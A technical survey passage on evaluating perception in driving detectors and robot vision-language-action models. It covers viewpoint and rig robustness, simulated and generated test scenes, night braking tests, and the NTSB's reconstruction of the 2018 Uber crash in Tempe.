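In *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for geometric changes, colour shifts and motion blur that would make ten driving detectors perform worse. The changes they found reduced the precision of one detector, BEVDet, to zero. PolarFormer, which makes more use of geometry, was the most robust.

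Using a network to search for difficult views also biases comparisons against that network. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) chose half of its images because they had fooled one network, so it reported results for the other half separately. Engineers comparing two detectors can avoid this bias by using a third to search for difficult views.

Newer vision models still differ widely in how well they handle changes in viewpoint. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested encoders on views increasingly far from the reference images. DINOv3 and CLIP were among the best overall, while SigLIP2 did much worse at extreme angles, although it was one of the most robust for one class of object. *PoseBench* (2026) found that the embeddings of such encoders generally contain information about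 an object's rotation, and that larger models don't always represent it better. This doesn't show that a detector built on the encoder recognises an overturned car. In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), most vision-language models judged a robot's progress on a task much less accurately when the example they compared it with came from another viewpoint.

### A blind region in a grid of tests

Suppose engineers test whether a mobile robot detects a person who is falling or has fallen. They test seven body angles, from upright (0°) to lying flat (90°), at each of five distances. Each cell shows how many times the robot detected the person in 20 trials at one angle and distance.

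| Distance | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 m | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 m | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| 8 m | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 11 | 5 |
| 10 m | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 6 | 1 |

The robot found 637 of 700 people (91%) overall, but only 23 of 80 (29%) in the four cells at the bottom right. A test set in which nearly everyone stands upright would give a higher average and might not include these cells.

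The engineers could have found the region with about half as many trials by first testing every other distance (2, 6 and 10 metres) and every other angle (0°, 30°, 60° and 90°), which makes 12 cells. Only the cell at 10 metres and 90° falls below a limit of 15 out of 20. They would then test its three untested neighbours, including the diagonal one, which all fall below the limit too. The two untested cells bordering these, at 8 metres and 60° and at 6 metres and 75°, both score 19, so the search would stop after 17 cells and 340 trials, with the whole region mapped.

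This approach, called adaptive sampling, works because the failures lie next to each other. The first round would have missed a single bad cell at 8 metres and 45°. The robot found 277 people in the 340 trials (81%), but this figure can't serve as an average because the engineers deliberately tested more of the difficult cases.

Guided searches can also help when there are too many variables for a grid. Alcorn and colleagues tried to make a classifier give a particular wrong answer by changing an object's pose. Random search succeeded in 78% of attempts, and a search guided by the slope of the classifier's score succeeded in 92%.

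### Moving a detector to another vehicle

A manufacturer may want to use one detector in a sports car, an SUV and a truck, each with its own arrangement of cameras, or rig. In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the rig by replaying identical traffic in the CARLA simulator with 14 different rigs. They trained four camera-based detectors on one rig at a time and tested them on others.

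Three of the four failed almost completely when the field of view changed. One reason may be that field of view changes how large objects appear. In an image 1,280 pixels wide, a person 1.7 metres tall at 20 metres appears 85 pixels high through a lens with a 65-degree field of view, but only 54 pixels high through a 90-degree lens. A detector that had learned to judge distance from apparent size using the first lens would place the person seen through the second at about 31 metres, which could dangerously delay a car's braking.

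Training on several rigs didn't solve the problem. Bader and colleagues trained one detector on a mixture of six rigs, using no more data than for a single rig. On three unfamiliar rigs, it still scored 38%, 71% and 48% below detectors trained on those rigs. All the detectors were weak. The best averaged a mean average precision of only 0.163 on its own rig, so the losses in a production system may differ in size.

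The researchers also tried to predict the losses from calibration data, which record each camera's position, direction and field of view. They combined the differences between two rigs into one distance. On unfamiliar pairs of rigs, the rank correlation between this distance and the measured losses was between 0.72 and 0.80 for three detectors, but only 0.10 for the fourth.

Bader and colleagues conclude that camera position matters most because it has the largest weight in their formula. But the formula adds distances and angles without converting them to a common scale, so the weights aren't comparable. Leaving out position barely affected the predictions for two of the three detectors, whereas leaving out the field of view cut the correlation for one of them from 0.72 to 0.33.

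Calibration can recover some of the lost performance. *UniDrive* (2024) uses it to project images from different rigs into a common set of virtual cameras. When the camera height changed, performance fell by more than 10% with an ordinary detector and by 3.0% with *UniDrive*.

Developers can also vary the apparent camera angle during training. *Towards Domain Generalization for Multi-view 3D Object Detection in Bird-Eye-View* (2023) trained detectors on one driving dataset and tested them on two others. Turning the training views from side to side helped on the dataset whose cameras pointed in different directions from the training cameras. Tilting the views up and down helped on the dataset whose cameras were probably at a different height. Developers therefore need to know how the new camera setup differs before they choose how to vary the angle. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous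 Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) tries to avoid this step by giving the driving model geometric information from a network trained on 3D scenes.

### Robot arms in altered scenes

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Many of these models score above 90% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one aspect of the scenes at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by each of five models they tested.

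| Model | Original | Camera | Lighting | Background | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 34.3 |

Of these four changes, moving the camera lowered performance the most for all five models. Some tests moved the camera to twice its original distance or by 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, although Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. A person would still recognise the objects, but few factories would move a camera that far without retraining the robot.

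Steady results under new lighting don't show that a model recognises objects regardless of lighting. When researchers blacked out the main camera, three models still completed 43 to 67% of the tasks using the camera on the robot's wrist, but they completed almost none when both cameras were blacked out.

In the layout tests, several models performed well with additional objects on the table but much worse when the target object was moved. They had apparently learned to reach for a location instead of recognising the object. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) confirmed this by removing a bottle of salad dressing from the scene. The robot still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper there.

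Fei and colleagues then retrained a model on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. Its success with altered cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The same software generated both the training and test variations, so these gains show that training on expected changes helps, but they are weaker evidence of how the model would handle unexpected ones. When the arm started in a different position, the model still succeeded only 30.3% of the time.

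Later models do better, but the gap hasn't closed. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus for a model with no additional training. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus but acknowledges that its method alone doesn't solve the problem of changed viewpoints.

A method's benefit can also depend on the base model. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) added the same method to two base models and tested each with and without it on the same tasks. With altered cameras, the method led the first model to succeed on 71 tasks it had otherwise failed and to fail 9 it had otherwise completed, for a McNemar statistic of 48. The second model gained 31 tasks and lost 28, for a statistic of 0.15, which chance could easily explain.

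Tests on real robots are much smaller. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compared a standard training method with a new one that uses several simultaneous views of each movement. With familiar camera positions, the two did about equally well, one completing 80 of 90 attempts and the other 79. With unfamiliar positions, the robot took headphones off a stand in 5 of 30 attempts after standard training and 14 of 30 after the new training.

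### Failing to recognise and failing to act

A robot may recognise a cup correctly but still drop it. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, therefore recorded whether the gripper came close to the right object, whether it grasped the object and whether the robot finished the task. The table gives each result as a percentage of simulated attempts.

| Model and tasks | Reached the right object | Grasped it | Finished |
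|---|---|---|---|
| π0, all tasks | 84.5 | 54.4 | 30.4 |
| π0, indirect descriptions and distracting objects | 38.9 | 17.2 | 10.6 |
| SpatialVLA, two unfamiliar objects | 17.7 | 12.5 | 3.1 |

In the first row, most failures came after the robot had reached the right object, which suggests a problem with movement. In the other two rows, the robot usually did not reach the right object. But reaching an object doesn't prove that the model recognised it, because a model that has memorised positions will also reach an object in its usual place. A better test puts the target in a new position beside a plausible alternative. When Fang and colleagues added an orange to a scene in which the robot had to fetch orange juice, every model often disturbed the wrong object.

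Asking a model what it sees gives more direct evidence. In *VLAN* (2026), a navigation test, one model named the obstacle correctly but still chose a failing route in 23.3% of cases. The researchers caution that the model may have identified the obstacle without locating it, which would still be a failure of perception.

*HumanCLAW* (2026) checks whether the target was in the camera image. In about half of the episodes, the simulated body never turned far enough to bring it into view. In 23% of the failures, the target was visible but the model didn't report it.

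Sorting failures by how they look is less reliable. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) attributes 32% of failures to misaligned grasps and 9% to perception, but some of the misaligned grasps may be perception errors, because a robot that misjudges an object's distance will also misalign its grasp.

If the robot has a separate detector, engineers can find out whether perception caused a failure by replacing the detector's output with the object's true position and repeating the task. If the robot now succeeds, perception was at fault. If it still fails, at least part of the problem lies in planning or movement. A model that turns images directly into movements has no detector output to replace, so engineers have to move, swap and remove objects instead.

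### Detecting people from mobile robots

Mobile robots have to find people from viewpoints that are rare in detectors' training data. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) ran a standard detector on video of pedestrians filmed from above. The detector found 43% of them in one scene, 26% in another, and 9% in a small trial of six frames taken from almost directly overhead. The main source of error was missed people rather than badly placed boxes. The videos came from fixed cameras and the robot was simulated, so the figures apply better to a robot guided by cameras mounted high on a wall than to one that carries its own.

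Developers of real robots also have to work within a budget. *Look Further* (2026) describes a delivery robot for apartment buildings that combines several cameras with a lidar that scans only one horizontal plane, because a full 3D lidar was too expensive. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) tested camera positions for a factory robot in a digital model before choosing a height of 40 centimetres.

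*Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) tested several ways for an orchard vehicle to detect people. A classifier that judged whether a camera image contained a person seemed to work on test datasets but did less well in the orchard. Mask R-CNN, which outlines each person, worked well there. Lidar reliably found people in reflective vests up to 4 metres away. The engineers deliberately used the vest as a shortcut, and this method fails when someone enters the orchard without one. They suggest running a second lidar method that doesn't depend on vests, so that the vehicle can recognise when a person isn't wearing one.

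## Simulated and generated test scenes

In a simulator, engineers can change a pedestrian's coat from white to black without changing the street, the light or the pose. The software draws each pedestrian from a 3D model, so it can also record which pixels the pedestrian covers. The label therefore stays exact in darkness or dense fog, where people labelling a photograph would have to guess. However, a detector may respond differently to a rendered street than to a real one.

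### Scoring pedestrians by attribute

Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila (2021), in *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving by Extraction of Object-Level Annotations*, used the CARLA simulator to find out which pedestrians a network recognises badly. Their version of CARLA marked pedestrian pixels but didn't record which of its 26 pedestrian figures each pixel belonged to, so they added a virtual sensor that sends out rays and identifies the first pedestrian they hit. This let them list each pedestrian's age, gender, skin colour and clothing colours, along with the fog density and the angle of the sun.

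They trained five copies of a segmentation network on 7,394 daytime images from one simulated town and calculated the IoU separately for each pedestrian. In one test, they placed the same figure at many points between 10 and 35 metres ahead. Scores fell with distance, as expected, but also when the figure stood on grass, 6 metres or more to the right. Pedestrians in the training images were mostly on pavements and crossings, so the network may have learned to expect them there, much as detector B relies on a crossing. Grass also changes the contrast around a person's legs, so engineers would need to repeat the test on paving of the same brightness to separate the two effects.

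Another test placed each of the 26 figures at the same spot, 12 metres ahead, by day and by night. The network had never trained on night scenes, and every figure scored much lower in the dark. The six children scored lowest, with an IoU below 5%, although they stood under a street lamp. How often a figure appeared in the training images didn't explain its score. One child appeared as often as one of the best-recognised adults but scored lower, even by day.

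Gannamaneni and colleagues warn against concluding that the network has trouble with children because of their age. The child figures are about half as tall as the adults, so their size may explain the gap. A child 6 metres away appears about as tall as an adult 12 metres away, so comparing the two would show how much of the gap remains at equal apparent size. By day, the network also scored lower on most of the light-skinned figures than on the others, but the figures differ in too many ways to attribute this to skin colour. The published results don't include a breakdown by clothing colour.

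Attributes can also combine. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, an article by Gannamaneni, gives the example of a pedestrian's location, contrast and occlusion jointly causing a low score. Suppose a detector has the following recall:

| | Light coat | Dark coat |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 98% | 97% |
| Night | 90% | 60% |

Engineers who start with a light coat by day and change one attribute at a time would find that a dark coat lowers performance by 1 point and night lowers it by 8. They might then expect about 89% for a dark coat at night, which is 29 points too high.

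### Driving towards a stop sign

To catch such combinations, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested every combination of their chosen settings in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. A simulated car drove towards a stop sign at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h). The researchers used three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, and four arrangements of objects around the sign, which gave 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Ten levels instead of three would have given 400,000, and the researchers call this growth a basic limitation of their design. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and added trees, bushes, graffiti and altered signs.

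Five detectors trained on everyday photographs looked for the sign. The researchers set any confidence below 0.20 to zero, averaged the five values and used their standard deviation as a measure of disagreement. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance and stay there as it drove on. For a speed v in km/h, a reaction time r in seconds and a friction coefficient f, the stopping distance in metres is:

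stopping distance = vr ÷ 3.6 + v² ÷ 250f

A reaction time of one second and a dry road (f = 0.75) give a stopping distance of about 26 metres, and the researchers used 25.55. Fog and a low sun impaired recognition most, especially when something also hid part of the sign. In clear weather, a parked ambulance alone kept the average near zero at the stopping distance, and the average passed 0.75 only within about 13.5 metres of the sign.

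In some scenarios the average rose and then fell as the car approached:

| Scenario | At 25.55 m | Later rise | Next fall | Steadily high from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain at night, ambulance in front of the sign | Near 0 | 0.68 at 16.55 m | 0.55 at 13.55 m | About 12.5 m |
| Heavy rain, fog and low sun, tree in front of the sign | 0.70 | Above 0.75 at 19.55 m | Well below 0.75 | About 8 m |
| Altered sign, clear day | 0.40 | 0.70 at 22.55 m | 0.42 at 16.55 m | About 8 m |
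| Altered sign, sun straight ahead | 0.40 | 0.82 at 19.55 m | 0.40 at 16.55 m | About 8 m |

A car that starts braking when confidence rises might release the brakes when confidence falls. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the last case partly to glare, but they had set the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, which they treat as night elsewhere. The same altered sign produced a similar pattern on a clear day, so the alteration is the more likely cause. Where a tree or an ambulance blocked the view, the visible part of the sign also changed as the car moved. A simulator can calculate how much of the sign is visible, and plotting confidence against that share would show whether the detectors were unstable or confidence fell because less of the sign was visible.

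The test was too lenient in rain because the researchers used the dry-road distance for every scenario, while the same formula gives 50.7 metres on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.25. Averaging confidence across detectors made the test strict in another respect, since four detectors with a confidence of 0.9 and one that misses the sign average only 0.72. The paper describes eight failures in detail from the 2,028 scenarios, which show how detection can fail but not how often it does.

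Two drives in a real car, both with a person standing partly in front of the sign, produced similar failures. On the slower drive, at up to 10 miles per hour, the five detectors' average passed 0.75 about 28 metres away, dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres and recovered at 7. At 25 miles per hour, it was still zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres. None of the five detectors found the sign, so their disagreement was very low when the failure was complete. These drives support the finding about partly hidden signs, but they didn't test fog, rain or darkness. CARLA's weather is simplified, and its camera doesn't blur at speed as a real one does.

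### Matching outputs, different reasons

A simulation can give the right overall recall and still fail to predict individual results. Suppose engineers film 200 pedestrians, rebuild each scene in a simulator and run a detector on both versions. It finds 160 pedestrians in each set, a recall of 80%. But if it finds 130 in both versions, 30 only in the real one, 30 only in the simulated one and 10 in neither, the results agree for 140 pedestrians, compared with about 136 for two unrelated sets of results with the same recall.

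Even when the outputs agree for every pair, the network may have used different parts of the scene. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fidelity*, give the example of a car that steers 20 degrees left in both versions, because of a pedestrian in the real image and because of a road sign in the synthetic one. They proposed Decisive Feature Fidelity (DFF), which compares maps of the pixels that decide the output. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *C-DFF*, extended it to Concept-Decisive Feature Fidelity (C-DFF), which groups those pixels into named parts of the scene:

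1. Software searches for the smallest change to the real image that moves the network's output to a chosen target.
2. It records how much each pixel changed, which gives a map of the decisive areas.
3. A separate segmentation network assigns every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, building or sky.
4. The software reduces both maps to a grid of 16 by 16 cells and averages the change over the cells of each class. The result is the importance of that concept.
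5. It repeats these steps for the synthetic image and calculates the mean squared difference between the two lists of importances.

The search in the first step minimises this quantity:

J = (s(x′) − t)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′)

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, s(x′) the network's output and t the target. The second term penalises large changes, and the third penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The weights w and λ set the strength of the penalties.

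Suppose the importances of road, building and sky are (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) in the real image and (0.2, 0.3, 0.1) in the synthetic one. The differences are −0.2, 0.2 and 0, so the C-DFF score is:

(0.04 + 0.04 + 0) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.027

A lower score means a closer match. The signed differences are more useful for repairs, because they show that in the synthetic image the network depends less on the road and more on the building.

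The score can also be high when the concepts have the same relative importance as in the real image. If the synthetic image needs twice as much change everywhere, its importances are (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) and the score is 0.06, more than twice as high as in the first example. A small object such as a distant pedestrian may cover only one or two of the 256 cells, so its importance is much noisier than that of the road.

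### Results on 2,126 pairs of images

Virtual KITTI 2 recreates some of the real drives in the KITTI dataset in computer graphics, frame by frame and from the same camera positions. The *C-DFF* study used 2,126 pairs of matching real and synthetic images and three networks. One network predicts a steering angle, and the other two are parts of the driving network YOLOP that mark the drivable area and the lane lines. The table lists the concepts whose average importance changed most between the real and synthetic images.

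| Network | More important in synthetic images | Less important in synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Terrain (+0.0097), wall (+0.0094), sky (+0.0076) | Traffic sign (−0.0090), truck (−0.0062), building (−0.0048) |
| Drivable area | Car (+0.0030), pole (+0.0030), wall (+0.0025) | Building, fence, truck |
| Lane lines | Wall (+0.0020), sky (+0.0018), pole (+0.0007) | Terrain, fence, traffic sign |

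If a lane-line network depends more on the sky in synthetic images, developers can examine how the sky is rendered. The steering results are much less reliable. In a check of 50 searches per network, the median steering search ended 0.404 from its target, about five times the stated criterion of 0.08. The medians for the drivable area and the lane lines were 0.001 and 0.009. At least half of the steering searches therefore failed to produce the intended change in output, and their maps may not show what determines the steering angle.

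Safaei and colleagues set pass marks at the scores that 90% or 95% of synthetic images in one group of scenes achieved, then applied those marks to other scenes. A high pass rate means the new scenes are about as faithful to real images as the earlier ones, but both groups could be unfaithful. *Quantifying Fidelity* mentions a firmer standard, which is to measure how much the maps differ between matched pairs of real images and use that difference as the limit.

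### Checking the measure with a planted shortcut

Decisive-area maps are attribution maps, which can mislead. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, therefore built a network whose shortcut they knew. They added a small patch to a corner of each image and retrained one copy of the steering network so that only the patch's brightness predicted the steering angle. They retrained a second copy on images in which the patch carried no information, so it had to keep using the road.

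On 60 new images, the researchers set the patch to match the original network's prediction. The outputs of both copies then agreed equally well with the original's, but the map for the copy that used the patch put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as expected by chance, compared with 0.7 times for the copy that used the road. The DFF distance from the original network was also about twice as large for the copy that used the patch. This is good evidence that the method can reveal a shortcut that output scores miss, at least when the shortcut is a compact patch away from the road. A similar experiment with the YOLOP networks didn't work.

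The same study compared 96 real images with counterparts from ten image generators. The rank correlation between output agreement and DFF distance was 0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. It would be close to −1 if closer agreement in outputs meant that the reasons behind them were also more similar.

Of these weak correlations, the one for the drivable area is the most convincing. When Safaei and colleagues measured the distances with a second, gradient-based explanation method, the two methods agreed closely for the drivable area (rank correlation 0.87) but not for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). Repeating the original search from slightly different starting points gave similar maps, so the disagreement comes mainly from the choice of method. For the steering and lane-line networks, we therefore can't tell which method, if either, shows what the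 network uses.

The outputs for real and generated images often didn't match. Even with the generator that copied its target images most closely, the drivable areas in the real and generated images had an average IoU of only 0.38. The study counts 426 of 2,880 comparisons as looking faithful despite a large difference in the maps, but "faithful" here means better than most of the other comparisons. One of the study's lane-line examples had an output agreement of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

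### Generated weather and rare objects

Vassilev and colleagues suggest using generative AI to produce more realistic weather and motion blur than CARLA does. Image-translation software such as CycleGAN changes the appearance of an existing image, for example to make a rendered street look real. Diffusion generators with the ControlNet add-on create images that follow a given layout of roads, vehicles and people. MagicDrive (2024) generates street views from a 3D layout, and UniSim (2023) simulates a car's sensors in a closed loop, so each new image depends on what the car has just done.

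A generator can change what is in a scene as well as how it looks. *Quantifying Fidelity* notes that image translation may remove a pedestrian or shift a lane boundary. The original label would then mark a person who is no longer in the image, and the detector would appear to miss someone. ControlNet makes the image follow the layout more closely but doesn't verify that the two match.

Generator errors can make a detector's recall look too low, but filtering the images with a second detector can make it look too high. Suppose engineers add fog to 1,000 pictures that each contain one pedestrian, and the generator erases 50 of the pedestrians. The detector under test finds 855 of the remaining 950, so its true recall is 90%, but engineers who didn't check the pictures would calculate 85.5%. Suppose the second detector finds no one in the 50 faulty pictures or in 80 of the 95 where the first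 detector missed a pedestrian, and the engineers discard all 130. The measured recall rises to 855 ÷ 870, or 98%, because they have discarded most of the difficult pictures along with the faulty ones. People should therefore review the rejected pictures beside the originals and discard only those in which the generator erased or moved the pedestrian.

A broken generator can also get high automatic scores. Three of the ten generators in the *Mechanism Parity* study, all trained with feedback from the steering network, produced badly distorted scenes. In a separate check, all 36 of their images failed a test of similarity to the intended picture. One of them still had the highest drivable-area agreement of the ten, with an average IoU of 0.58, and another had the best C-DFF score for lane lines. Engineers need to reject visibly faulty images before they compare outputs or maps, but a visual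 check alone isn't enough, since image quality didn't predict detection in *FogDrive*.

Training a generator to reproduce the decisive areas might improve it. Safaei and colleagues reported that this reduced the DFF distance for all three networks on scenes kept back for testing. The later study found no significant improvement over ordinary training for any of the networks. It retrained the generators, whereas the earlier study adjusted only their settings. The test procedures also differed, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

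All these comparisons need a real image of the same scene, which doesn't exist for a rare object that engineers have invented. They can still test the generator on conditions they can film. In a fog chamber like the one Bijelic and colleagues used, engineers could photograph a dummy pedestrian in clear air and in real fog, then add generated fog to the clear picture. If a detector misses the dummy at the same distances in both foggy versions, engineers have some reason to trust the generator for fog of that density. They would need to test it separately for snow, or for a person lying on the road.

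## Track tests, crash investigations and fleet records

A track test drives the whole vehicle towards a physical dummy, using real headlamps and brakes in real darkness. It shows whether the car stops in time, which a test of the detector alone cannot. But if the car hits the dummy, the cause could be the detector, the confidence threshold, the software that plans the braking or the brakes themselves.

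### A braking test in the dark

The US safety standard FMVSS 127, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2024, includes a night-time test in which a car approaches an adult mannequin at a set speed and the driver does not brake. The mannequin crosses the road (with the car travelling at up to 60 km/h), stands in the car's path (up to 55 km/h) or moves along it (up to 65 km/h). Ambient light may not exceed 0.2 lux, so the headlamps provide almost all the illumination, and testers use both low and high beams. The car passes only if it doesn't touch the mannequin.

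At 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 17 metres to stop. A mannequin that starts 4 metres to the side and walks at 5 km/h reaches the middle of the car's path in 2.9 seconds, during which the car would travel 48 metres. The system has about 31 metres, or 1.8 seconds, to recognise the mannequin and decide to brake. At 40 km/h the stopping distance is less than 8 metres, so a car can pass the test at that speed with a detector that would be too slow at 60 km/h.

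Carmakers objected to the no-contact requirement, but NHTSA kept it when it made minor technical changes in November 2024. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, from 2026, still gives 2029 as the year automatic emergency braking becomes compulsory on light vehicles. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for buyers, has tested pedestrian braking in darkness since 2018. A car can earn some points by slowing down without stopping. A car with a poor score can still be sold, but one that fails FMVSS 127 will not be legal to sell in the United States once the standard applies.

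A few successful runs are weak evidence of reliability. A car that avoids the mannequin only 55% of the time would still pass all five runs of a five-run test about one time in 20. To rule out a success rate below 95% with 95% confidence, testers would need 59 successful runs in a row.

NHTSA published its first pedestrian protection results in September 2026. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, 102 models from 10 manufacturers met the new criteria. These tests measure the risk of injury to the head, hips, legs and knees when a car hits someone, so a car with no pedestrian detector could pass. NHTSA assesses pedestrian braking separately.

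### Clothing that helps drivers and confuses cars

Reflective clothing makes people easier for human drivers to see at night. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024) examined whether such clothing also helps automatic braking. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, produced the study and publicised it in January 2025.

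The researchers drove three 2023 car models at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road. The mannequin wore black clothing, white clothing, or black clothing with either a reflective jacket or reflective strips. The strips followed a "biological motion" pattern, which marks the moving parts of the body so that drivers recognise a person walking. Light towers set the road lighting at the crossing to 0, 10 or 20 lux. The cars used low beams for all 12 combinations of clothing and lighting, and high beams for one further condition, black clothing with no road lighting.

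| Result | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that ended in a collision | 84% | 88% |
| Speed reduction: black clothing, low beams, no road lighting | 0% | 30% |
| Speed reduction: black clothing, high beams, no road lighting | 40% | 68% |
| Speed reduction: reflective strips | 0% | 0% |

The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped completely in all but one trial and had a collision rate of 2%. One collision rounds to 2% if there were between 41 and 66 trials, so the researchers probably ran each of the 13 conditions four or five times. With so few runs per condition, the large differences between cars are more reliable than small differences between outfits.

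The CX-5 performed worse with the strips. It slowed by 30% for a mannequin in plain black, which would reduce a 40 km/h impact to 28 km/h, but didn't slow at all when strips were added to the same clothing. On an unlit road, the CR-V didn't slow for the mannequin with or without strips, so that comparison can't show whether they made it perform worse. On a lit road, it slowed somewhat for plain black clothing, so the strips probably did make it perform worse there.

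This experiment resembles the paired image tests, since only the clothing changes while the mannequin, road and speed stay the same. The images contain no editing artefacts, but other things may have changed along with the strips. Glare from the strips could have caused the camera to darken the rest of the picture, hiding the outline of the body. Or the camera may have recorded the body clearly enough, and the detector may have failed to recognise a person broken up by bright lines. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be insufficient or the detection algorithms too brittle, but their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Replaying the camera images through the detector with the strips painted out would help to distinguish them.

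The Forester identifies people with a pair of forward cameras, so darkness alone doesn't prevent cameras from doing this. The cars differ in too many other ways to conclude that the second camera explains its success.

The CR-V did poorly despite a good official rating. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, reports that IIHS had earlier rated the CR-V's night-time pedestrian braking "advanced" and the Forester's "superior", the highest rating. IIHS hadn't rated the CX-5 at night. The mannequins in the standard rating test wear black shirts and blue trousers, so a manufacturer that tunes its system to the test has little reason to check other clothing.

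Crash records support the same conclusion. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports that automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, so the average is a poor guide to the benefit for the people at greatest risk.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo SUV operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, used the vehicle's logs to reconstruct what the software had calculated. Its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, gives the sequence, timed to fractions of a second.

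| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 s | Other (from lidar) | Not moving |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
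| 1.5 s | Unknown | Not moving, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Moving into the SUV's path |

The sensors had detected an object more than five seconds before the crash. The SUV, travelling at 71 km/h, was then about 110 metres away and needed roughly 25 metres to stop. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It could have braked without a correct label, but only if it predicted that the object ahead would cross the SUV's path.

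The software couldn't correctly predict Herzberg's path because of how it handled changes in classification. It predicted where an object would go from the object's previous positions and a likely goal for its class, such as continuing along a lane. Whenever the class changed, it stopped using the earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but after each change the software treated her as a new object with no history of movement, and therefore as stationary. When it classified her as a "vehicle" or "bicycle" for long enough, it predicted that she would continue along the lane.

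If an object is 6 metres to the left of the car's path and a second later is 4.6 metres to the left, it is approaching at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the path in a little over three seconds. Without the earlier position, the software cannot calculate the object's sideways speed, and if it assumes that speed is zero, it will predict that the object stays outside the path. Had the software kept the positions, it could have avoided this error even if the detector had given the wrong class every time.

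The software didn't recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then delayed its response by one second. Uber had added the delay so that false alarms wouldn't cause sudden braking. The SUV was still travelling at 63 km/h just before it hit Herzberg.

The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing. The imaginary detector B has a similar weakness, because it learned from its training images to find people only on painted stripes. But Uber's engineers had built the weakness into the rules for predicting movement, so no test of the network's visual features would have found it.

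The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and its weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The perception errors are therefore one part of the explanation, though logged data made them unusually clear. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed, then ran the recorded sensor data through the new version. By Uber's account, the new version recognised the pedestrian about 88 metres away and would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is good evidence that the changes fixed this case, but the developers made them knowing what had happened in the crash.

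### Tesla's system for noticing poor visibility

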